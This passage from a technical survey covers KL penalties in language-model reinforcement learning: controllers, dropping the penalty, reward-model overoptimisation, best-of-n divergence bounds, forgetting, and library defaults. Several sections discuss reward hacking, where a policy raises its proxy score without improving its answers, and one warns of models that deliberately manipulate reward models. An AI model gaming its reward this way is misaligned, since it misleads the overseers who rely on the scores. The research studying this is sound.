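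*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a vision-language model, uses a PID controller to address slow responses. The controller adjusts β using the current error, the accumulated past error, and the latest change in the error. The target KL is 0.15 nats per token, with an allowed range of 0.10 to 0.20. If the KL stays at 0.25, the current error raises β by 3% at each step. The accumulated error raises it further, by an amount that grows to at most another 25% per step after about 50 steps. The paper reports that this controller settles faster and overshoots less than a rule based on the current error alone.

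These errors are absolute, so the settings only work for a KL averaged per token. If the KL were summed over 1,000 tokens instead, the errors and the changes in β would be about 1,000 times too large. Ziegler's relative error avoids this problem as long as the target and the measured KL are in the same unit.

Adaptive control has become less common. Ivison and colleagues, who used a fixed β, noted in 2024 that most recent implementations had moved away from adaptive control. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes current practice as using a small fixed coefficient or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, no KL term.

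### Hard limits and early stopping

A penalty discourages movement away from the reference model but does not forbid it. A hard limit excludes results above a chosen KL. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined a hard limit with adaptive control of the penalty coefficient. The team tried initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because they had found that higher KLs went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. They applied this limit only to finished runs, so it did not constrain training. Because they discarded the runs above it, none of the paper's KLs exceed 20.

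DeepSeek-V3.2's mask drops below-average responses once their estimated divergence from the sampling policy passes a threshold. This acts as a limit during training, but it does not cap the policy's total movement, because the mask applies only to some responses and the divergence is measured from the sampling policy.

The simplest restraint is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, which the next section discusses. Choosing when to stop is difficult. Ivison and colleagues extended one run to three passes over the prompts and tested the model along the way. Scores for following precise instructions peaked after about half a pass, and scores for grade-school mathematics peaked after one. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising throughout. They used one pass for their other experiments, partly because longer training occasionally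 collapsed.

A team can also limit how long the policy trains on the least reliable reward. DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. According to the report, more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without improving its answers. The small KL coefficient was evidently not enough to prevent reward hacking.

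### Training without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training reasoning models, removed the KL term. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning can move a long way from where it started, so the restriction is not needed. This is a good argument against a strong penalty towards a fixed reference, but it is less convincing against a weak penalty or one whose reference moves with the policy. A better reason to remove the term is that DAPO uses a verifiable reward, so there is no reward model to exploit.

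Many later recipes also omit the KL term. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so to encourage exploration, and *AgentMath* (2025) gives the same reason and cites DAPO. *F-GRPO* (2026) also follows DAPO, but it tested versions with a penalty for comparison and found that a coefficient of 0.001 worked better than 0.01. A KL term in a paper's printed loss is not enough to show that the paper used a penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) prints a GRPO loss with a KL term and defines the estimator, but its list of settings gives β as 0.0.

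The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a relatively weak penalty or none could give better results in some domains, including mathematics. The model was trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, so using one coefficient for everything would be a compromise. The finding also fits the difference in rewards, since mathematical answers are easy to check and general requests need a learned judge.

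By 2026, developers were also dropping the penalty for agents, models that use tools over many turns. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed it to speed up improvement. Recent recipes for Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. An earlier Kimi recipe from 2025 included a penalty using the k2 estimator, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*.

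The clearest evidence of a trade-off between stability and reward comes from TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. Lambert, who worked on it, says that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. Shah and colleagues also saw instability in their asynchronous runs without a penalty.

Removing the penalty also makes it more important to check for lost abilities. *Euston* describes tests of general ability as essential even at its coefficient of 0.001, because the policy is so free to move. A team that removes the reference model saves memory and computation but can no longer log the KL from it during training. A team that wants this log can keep the reference model for measurement alone. Lambert shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0 in which the logged KL first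 rises and then wanders while the reward keeps improving, and he calls this pattern healthy.

Some problems associated with removing the penalty can also occur when it is weak. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without supervised fine-tuning, had a coefficient of 0.001 and still mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek addressed this in R1 by adding a reward for using one language. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, a coefficient of 0.02 did not preserve the variety that helps a theorem prover when it has many attempts at each problem. After GRPO training, the prover did better than the original model with a few attempts but worse with many.

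Developers of agents still constrain the policy to some extent. Lambert says their main concern is now the gap between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the text, which widens in long interactions. In TMax, instability increased in conversations with more than 10 model turns and was absent in those with fewer than five.

One response, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO; Qi et al., 2026), replaces PPO's clipping of probability ratios with a mask based on total variation. For a single sampled token, this is the absolute difference between the token's old and new probabilities. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10, far outside PPO's usual range, but a difference of 0.0009. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 has a ratio of 1.6 and a difference of 0.3, so total variation treats it as a much larger change. GLM-5 and Kimi use masks for the same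 purpose. Like PPO's clipping, these masks don't limit the total distance from the initial model.

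## Using KL as a measure of how far a model was optimised

Researchers also use KL to measure how far training has moved a model from its initial policy. Many papers plot reward against KL(π_θ‖π_init), with one point for each checkpoint or each finished run. The KL is usually summed over the response. A higher curve means more reward at the same KL.

### Why plots use the square root

Plots of reward against KL often use √KL on the horizontal axis. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward rose roughly linearly with √KL. The paper explains this with a series expansion. For a small policy change of size δ, KL grows in proportion to δ². Reward grows in proportion to δ, because the initial policy has not been optimised for this reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. The gain in reward is therefore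 proportional to √KL.

In the two-token example, raising token A's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ adds δ to the expected reward and about 2δ² nats to the KL, so the gain should be about √(KL/2). At (0.55, 0.45) this formula gives 0.050, which is correct. At (0.8, 0.2) it gives 0.310 instead of 0.300, and at (0.999, 0.001) it gives 0.585 instead of 0.499. The paper takes its straight lines of reward against √KL as a sign that most RLHF training stays where the approximation holds. The lines were also roughly parallel for models of different sizes scored by the same reward model, so a team might be able to predict a large model's reward from the training of a small one.

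The reward on these plots comes from the reward model whose score the policy is trained to maximise, so it may overstate quality. To check this, the Anthropic team split its human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. Both models gave similar scores at first, but later in training the unused one gave lower scores.

### A reward model in place of people

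Gao and colleagues studied this gap systematically, and many later plots follow theirs. Collecting human judgements for every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, and used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy selects the best of n responses, and scored the results with the gold model.

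The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL(π_θ‖π_init), and the initial policy's score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. This β is fitted to the results and is not the penalty coefficient, which was zero in nearly all of these experiments. The two are easy to confuse because multiplying out the best-of-n formula gives α·√KL − β·KL, which looks like a reward minus a KL penalty.

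The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, a KL of 4 nats, and return to its starting value at d = 4, a KL of 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

One of the paper's examples shows the decline on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on individual questions are erratic, though, and the proxy's top response out of 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

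The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at zero, so it must fail near the start of training. However, alternatives with a finite slope either fitted or extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, which supports using KL as a scale within one method.

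Gao and colleagues separate two causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is independent noise added to the gold score to give the proxy score. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. This noise slows the gold score's rise but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

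This suggests retraining the reward model on new responses as the policy moves. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the formula predicts that k rounds raise the final gold score by β·d·log k. The paper did not test this prediction.

The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out labellers' errors about what people really want. It also used GPT-3 models, which the paper considers too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The paper warns that the trends may not hold for models that can.

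### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL for best-of-n but calculated it with the formula mentioned earlier:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial policy can be derived using u, the share of the initial policy's responses that have lower reward than a given response. For an ordinary sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n samples, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, the KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16, and about 10 for n = 60,000.

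The derivation treats u as continuous, which requires each response to have negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, as in the two-token example. Best-of-n returns token A unless all n draws are B, so A's probability is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

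| n | Probability of A | True KL | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

The true KL never exceeds log 2, while the formula's value grows without limit. If all responses have different rewards and none has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)·δ. For n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is less than 0.0005 nats. For n = 60,000, the error bound stays below 0.1 nats only if δ is about 10⁻¹¹ or less. Long, open-ended answers can easily meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, using a reward that favoured likely responses, the formula clearly overestimated the KL even at n ≈ 20.

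The formula also fails when rewards are tied, however long the responses are. If an automatic check gives each response 1 or 0, half of the initial policy's responses are correct, and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the true KLs are the same as in the table. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate based on ε, the initial policy's probability of the winning response. It is close to the usual formula when n·ε is small and approaches log(1/ε) when n·ε is large.

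A plot comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning may mix two kinds of KL on one axis. The best-of-n values come from a formula and may be too high, while the reinforcement learning values are sample estimates that depend on the estimator, mask and sampling settings described in earlier sections. Correcting any overestimate in the formula moves the best-of-n points to the left, so best-of-n performs at least as well for its KL as published plots suggest.

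### Comparing methods at equal KL

Even when KL is computed exactly, Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how strongly different methods optimise. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to push it past its peak. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, so its movement accumulates. Some of this movement may be unrelated to the reward. For example, a policy that switches between equally good synonyms adds KL without changing its score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and then reached a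 higher gold peak.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, so the penalty worked like early stopping. A plot of the proxy score alone would have made the penalty look like an improvement. The team tested this with one policy size and one proxy size, and warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

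Later papers show other ways these plots can mislead. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that the curve for ordinary RLHF was hook-shaped, because the KL overshot and then came back down as training converged. The policy can therefore reach the same KL twice with different rewards, and a rule that stops training at a target KL may stop it too early.

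*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compared its own algorithm with PPO at several penalty coefficients. The two had almost the same reward at the same KL, apart from what looked like noise. But GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred the new algorithm's responses at every coefficient. This is weak evidence that the algorithm is better, because the judging used only 32 prompts per dataset and the policies had a billion parameters. But it suggests that two models can match on reward and KL and still differ in quality if the reward model misses the difference.

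### Direct alignment methods

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can still train a model too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty coefficients each. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

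Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased. When the KL penalty was weak, quality often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model's quality began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all when trained with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall therefore seems well established, but these data do not show which formula describes it.

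### What a small KL guarantees

A small KL limits how much the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of responses that are correct or are refusals, can differ between two models. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference is at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the share can change by at most 10 percentage points. From 2 nats upwards the bound is too loose to be useful, and RLHF runs often end well above that. A rare behaviour can still become much more common at a small KL. Raising its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred can require as little as 0.08 nats.

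Reward model scores usually have no fixed limits, so even a small KL may not limit the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, then for any average reward, however high, some policy achieves it with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

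Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely gives a response with an enormous reward. If that response has reward t and probability q under the initial policy, raising its probability to a adds about a·t to the average reward and about a·log(a/q) nats to the KL divergence. The table shows two ways to gain 10 units of reward.

| Reward t | Probability a | KL if q = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if q = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
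|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the response becomes more extreme when the tail is heavy, but stays near 10 nats when it is light. If the extreme rewards come from errors and the true value is light-tailed, a policy that exploits the heavy tail ends up no better than the initial one. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

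They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores were close to a normal distribution, although its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, and the best they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same KL, a policy could instead give only responses that score in roughly the top 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses.

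The theorem shows that harmful low-KL policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, rules out this low-KL failure. The reassuring result assumes that errors don't depend on the true value, but real errors probably do. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on some kinds of response than on others.

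Another option is to change the divergence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of π_θ/π_ref under the policy, minus 1. Making a response a million times as likely multiplies this ratio by a million, but adds only about 14 to its logarithm, which is what KL averages. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average reward is at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. A small χ² therefore limits the gain even when the reward has a heavy tail, as long as that standard deviation is finite. The paper's experiments don't cleanly compare χ² with the reverse KL, though, because the KL penalty they use is k3 in the loss, which has a different gradient.

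### KL as a predictor of forgetting

KL may also predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures the forward KL, KL(π_init‖π_θ), on prompts from the new task. This requires no data from the old tasks, which are too numerous to list for a general-purpose model.

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes is for forward KL in a toy experiment. A small network that could already recognise pictures of clothing was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Runs with reinforcement learning and with different supervised labels all fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL. Reverse KL had an R² of 0.93, while measures of how much the weights changed reached at most 0.58. For a 3-billion-parameter language model learning mathematics, science questions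 or tool use, forward KL had an R² of 0.71.

The reinforcement learning runs on language models had no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why they forgot less than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training. In support, they prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π_θ‖π_init) among the policies that always pass. However, they predict forgetting with the KL in the opposite order, KL(π_init‖π_θ). In the toy task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of algorithm may matter less than the policy it produces.

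*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across its models, methods and tasks. This gives an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. The table shows some of the results for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | New task | Training | Forward KL | Forgetting |
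|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | General knowledge | Supervised, on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama | General knowledge | Supervised, on its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama | General knowledge | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama | Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The Llama model trained with GRPO had a much larger KL than the Qwen model but forgot nothing. Differences in response length between tasks could explain part of this if the KLs are sums over tokens. But they can't explain why, of the two supervised Llama runs on the same task, the one with the larger KL forgot less. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise. GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting for each model and task, so KL separated reinforcement learning from supervised training better than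 it ranked the supervised runs.

They also tested the penalty by training with GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0. Removing the penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Both teams therefore credit on-policy data for the milder forgetting, but they disagree about how well KL predicts it. Neither team tested the largest models. For now, a large KL on the new task is a reason to test the old abilities, but those tests are still worth running when the KL is small.

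## How software libraries compute, penalise and log KL

Most teams train language models with an open-source library, whose default settings apply unless the team changes them. These defaults differ between libraries, and sometimes between training methods in the same library. A paper's β is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the software.

Two widely used libraries are TRL, from Hugging Face, and verl, from ByteDance. TRL has a separate trainer for each training method. verl lets the user combine a training method with a KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. The table gives the defaults from Hugging Face's PPO trainer documentation, its *GRPO Trainer* page, and verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to settings and metrics.

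| | TRL, PPO | TRL, GRPO | verl, KL in the reward | verl, KL in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Development version, marked experimental | Development version after 1.6.0 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| On by default | Yes | No | No | No |
| Estimator | k1 | k3 | k1 | k3 |
| Coefficient | 0.05 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KL over tokens | Sum per response | Mean over pooled tokens | Sum per response | Mean over pooled tokens |
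| Reference | Copy of the starting policy | Starting policy, with optional updates | Starting policy | Starting policy |
| Metric for KL from π_ref | `objective/kl` | `kl` | `actor/reward_kl_penalty` | `actor/kl_loss` |
| Metric for KL from π_old | `policy/approxkl_avg` | None | `actor/ppo_kl` | `actor/ppo_kl` |

### TRL

The PPO trainer adds up the token estimates for each response, multiplies the sum by `kl_coef`, and subtracts the result from the reward model's score. The `kl_estimator` option accepts k1, the default, or k3. Hugging Face uses Schulman's words to say that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator", but Schulman was writing about how accurately it measures KL. k1 is the safer choice here because this trainer puts the estimate in the reward, where k3 caused full or partial collapse at every β in the on-policy tests by Shah and colleagues.

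The metric `objective/non_score_reward` is essentially β times the summed token estimates, so dividing its absolute value by `kl_coef` gives the KL in nats per response. For example, a penalty of 0.3 with a coefficient of 0.05 gives a KL of 6 nats. Comparing this result with `objective/kl` shows whether that metric is also a sum. Hugging Face warns that `policy/approxkl_avg` is a different quantity, because it compares consecutive policies. The PPO trainer samples at a temperature of 0.7 by default and the GRPO trainer at 1, which may also make their KLs differ.

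The GRPO trainer adds k3 to the loss and differentiates it. The coefficient, `beta`, defaults to 0 because several studies found that GRPO works without a KL penalty. At 0, the trainer does not load a reference model, which saves memory, and does not log `kl`, so a run with the default settings has no record of how far the policy moved from its starting point.

The `loss_type` option controls how both the reward term and the KL term are averaged. The default, `dapo`, divides by the number of unmasked tokens in the whole accumulated batch. The `grpo` option averages within each response first, and `dr_grpo` divides by a fixed maximum length. The `bnpo` option divides by the number of tokens in the local batch, so the result can depend on how the data is split between devices. If each device processes one response at a time, `bnpo` is equivalent to `grpo`.

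Users can also let the reference move by turning on `sync_ref_model`. Every 512 steps, by default, the trainer then mixes the current policy into the reference:

π_ref ← 0.6 · π_θ + 0.4 · π_ref

After three of these updates, the starting model's share of the reference is 0.4³, or about 6%. With a mixing weight of 1 and an interval of 400 steps, the trainer would replace the reference completely every 400 steps, as DeepSeek-R1's first stage did. Hugging Face also writes that clipping keeps updates close to "the reference policy", but the accompanying formula compares π_θ with π_old rather than with this reference model.

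Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists TRL settings for reproducing published methods. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, but its entry sets β = 0.001, taken from DeepSeek-R1, with a comment that the *DeepSeekMath* paper doesn't specify its settings. The DeepSeek-R1 entry also sets β = 0.001, but it leaves `loss_type` at the default, while the *DeepSeekMath* entry selects `grpo`, so the two entries average the KL differently at the same β. Neither entry turns on reference updates, so neither fully reproduces DeepSeek-R1's penalty.

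TRL's RLOO trainer computes the KL without gradients and includes it in the reward, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 1.9.0. Switching from the GRPO trainer to the RLOO trainer therefore moves the penalty from the loss to the reward, even if β stays the same.

### verl

verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* describes a separate switch for each placement. Setting `actor_rollout_ref.actor.use_kl_loss` to true puts the penalty in the loss, with `kl_loss_type` as the estimator and `kl_loss_coef` as the coefficient. Setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward` to true puts it in the reward, with `kl_penalty` as the estimator and `kl_ctrl.kl_coef` as the coefficient. A paper that reports "a KL coefficient of 0.001 in verl" could mean either one, since both have that default.

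verl calls the estimators `kl` (k1), `mse` (k2) and `low_var_kl` (k3). It also offers `abs`, the absolute value of the log-ratio, which does not estimate a KL divergence. In the two-token example with π_θ = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), `abs` averages 0.559, while the true KL is 0.193.

verl's *Config Explanation* marks `low_var_kl` and the coefficient of 0.001 as settings for GRPO. A user who turns on the KL loss and changes nothing else gets k3 at DeepSeek-R1's coefficient, but averages it over pooled tokens. The *Euston* recipe used verl and also reports 0.001. When a published coefficient equals the default, it may not be the result of any tuning.

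Including the KL penalty in the reward can cause problems with GRPO. verl's source code adds up each response's token rewards, subtracts the group's mean, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the token rewards already include the KL penalty, the division rescales the penalty too, which probably explains why Yao and colleagues' runs collapsed.

verl's RLOO function doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and Shah and colleagues used RLOO for their on-policy runs. Someone who copies their KL settings but trains with GRPO will get a different penalty. Setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false removes the division, but it is true by default.

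verl also includes Ziegler's adaptive controller for penalties in the reward. TRL once had this controller as well, but according to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, its developers deleted it in the rewrite that followed version 0.11.4. verl's version updates the coefficient by

β_new = β · (1 + e · n / horizon)

Here e is the relative error, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2, and n is the number of steps since the last update. The default horizon is 10,000. If n counts the 1,024 prompts in a default batch, β can change by up to about 2% per batch, as in Ziegler's original rule. If n counts each batch as one step, β can change by at most 0.002% per batch.

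The meaning of the default target of 0.1 also depends on whether KL is summed or averaged over tokens. For a 512-token response, a sum of 0.1 nats is about 0.0002 nats per token, while an average of 0.1 nats per token is a sum of about 51 nats. The two pages also give different instructions for turning the controller on. The Chinese guide lists `kl_adapter` as a controller type, but the source code accepts only `fixed` and `adaptive` and raises an error for anything else.

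verl can log five KL metrics:

| Metric | Models compared | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| `actor/kl_loss` | Policy and reference | With KL in the loss |
| `actor/reward_kl_penalty` | Policy and reference | With KL in the reward |
| `actor/ppo_kl` | Policy and sampling policy | By default |
| `rollout_corr/kl` | Inference engine and trainer, estimated directly | With off-policy diagnostics |
| `rollout_corr/k3_kl` | Inference engine and trainer, estimated with k3 | With off-policy diagnostics |

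With both KL penalties off, the only KL metric in a standard verl log is `actor/ppo_kl`. By default, verl splits 1,024 prompts into batches of 256, so it makes four updates before generating new text. The metric measures only how much the policy changes during those four updates.

### Settings in other libraries

Shah and colleagues recommend using k1 in the reward and list the settings for it in three libraries. The third, SkyRL, is for training agents on long tasks.

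| Library | Settings for k1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left off |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

The verl settings still match the July 2026 guide. OpenRLHF has renamed its options, and one of its example commands now uses `--algo.kl.use_loss`, `--algo.kl.estimator` and `--algo.kl.init_coef`. Scripts with the old names may need updating before they run.

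OpenRLHF uses the same option to set the KL estimator whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. This makes it easy to turn on `--algo.kl.use_loss` with the k1 estimator, which adds a loss term whose gradient averages zero in on-policy training. The example command avoids this by using k2. It sets the coefficient to 0.00001, which is a hundredth of verl's default but is not OpenRLHF's own default.

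Open Instruct, a library from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the KL penalty in the loss with a fixed coefficient of 0.05, according to Lambert. TRL's PPO trainer also uses 0.05 by default, but puts the penalty in the reward.

Shah and colleagues report that Prime Intellect seems to have removed the KL loss term entirely from its Prime-RL library. They had used Prime-RL for their asynchronous experiments, so anyone repeating those runs with KL in the loss may need to use an older version or add the term back. If a paper names Prime-RL without giving a version, readers can't tell whether this penalty was available.

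### Corrections to the gradient

When the loss includes k3, the gradient of k3 does not match the gradient of the reverse KL that the objective usually contains. TRL and verl now offer different corrections, and OpenRLHF's example avoids the problem by using k2.

TRL's `use_bias_correction_kl` option, which is off by default, multiplies k3 by the importance weight π_θ/π_old, following *DeepSeek-V3.2*. As an earlier section showed, this multiplication gives the reverse-KL gradient at each token only if the program differentiates the weight. Hugging Face's description doesn't state whether it does, so users who depend on the correction need to check the code.

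verl's correction is a plus sign at the end of the estimator's name. With `k3+`, the program reports the value of k3 but takes its gradient from k2. A common way to do this, called a straight-through estimator, is to write the loss as

k2 − frozen(k2) + frozen(k3)

A frozen term has a value but no gradient. The first two terms cancel in value, which leaves k3, but only the first contributes a gradient. `k1+` works the same way, except that its value is k1. The `+` suffix matters only in the loss, since a penalty in the reward has no gradient of its own.

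In the two-token example, the correct gradient is 0.222 whether the batch came from the current policy, (0.8, 0.2), or from an older policy, (0.5, 0.5).

| Penalty in the loss | Current policy's tokens | Older policy's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain k3 | 0.300 | 0.638 |
| k2, or k3 with k2's gradient | 0.222 | 0.414 |
| k3 with a differentiated importance weight | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The k2 correction is enough when the program makes one update per batch. With several updates, it also needs an importance weight, which verl's description of the plus sign omits. None of these corrections accounts for a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so they still differ from putting k1 in the reward.

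TRL's GRPO trainer has another KL setting, `off_policy_mask_threshold`, which implements the response mask from *DeepSeek-V3.2* and is separate from `beta`. Hugging Face gives an example value of 0.5, at which the mask removes a below-average response only if its tokens have become at least 39% less likely on average.

### Argument order and averaging in PyTorch

PyTorch, the software that these libraries run on, has a general function for KL divergence, `kl_div(input, target)`. It expects `input` to contain log-probabilities and `target` to contain ordinary probabilities, and it computes

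Σ target · (log target − input)

This is KL(target‖input), so the function's second argument comes first in the mathematical notation. The argument order suits supervised learning, where the model's prediction comes first and the correct answer second, but in RLHF it makes it easy to compute the divergence in the wrong direction. With the two-token policies, passing the policy as `input` and the reference as `target` gives 0.223, the forward KL. Getting the reverse KL of 0.193 requires passing the reference's log-probabilities as `input` and the policy's probabilities as `target`.

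The function also accepts log-probabilities as the target with `log_target=True`. If a program passes ordinary probabilities as `input` by mistake, the forward calculation gives −1.19. A user can spot that error because KL divergence is never negative, but swapping the two models gives a plausible positive number.

The `reduction` option determines how the KL is averaged. `batchmean` sums all the elements and divides by the size of the first dimension only. For a batch of eight 100-token responses, with a two-token vocabulary and a KL of 0.193 at every position, it returns 19.3.

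| Setting | Shape of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `batchmean` | 8 × 100 × 2 | 19.3 |
| `batchmean` | 800 × 2 | 0.193 |
| `mean` | Either | 0.096 |

The first result is a sum per response, and the second is an average per token. The `mean` setting also divides by the vocabulary size, so a vocabulary of 150,000 would make the KL 150,000 times too small. None of these settings excludes padding, but a program can do so by choosing `reduction="none"`, summing over the vocabulary, and applying its own mask.

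In `kl_div`, the target is the distribution that the average runs over, but in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, it is the other distribution. TorchRL's function `k3_kl_token_estimate(target_log_prob, log_prob)` takes the sampled tokens' log-probabilities under two models and estimates KL(sampling distribution‖target distribution). `log_prob` comes from the model that generated the tokens. For the usual RLHF penalty, the target is the reference model, so its log-probabilities are the first argument.

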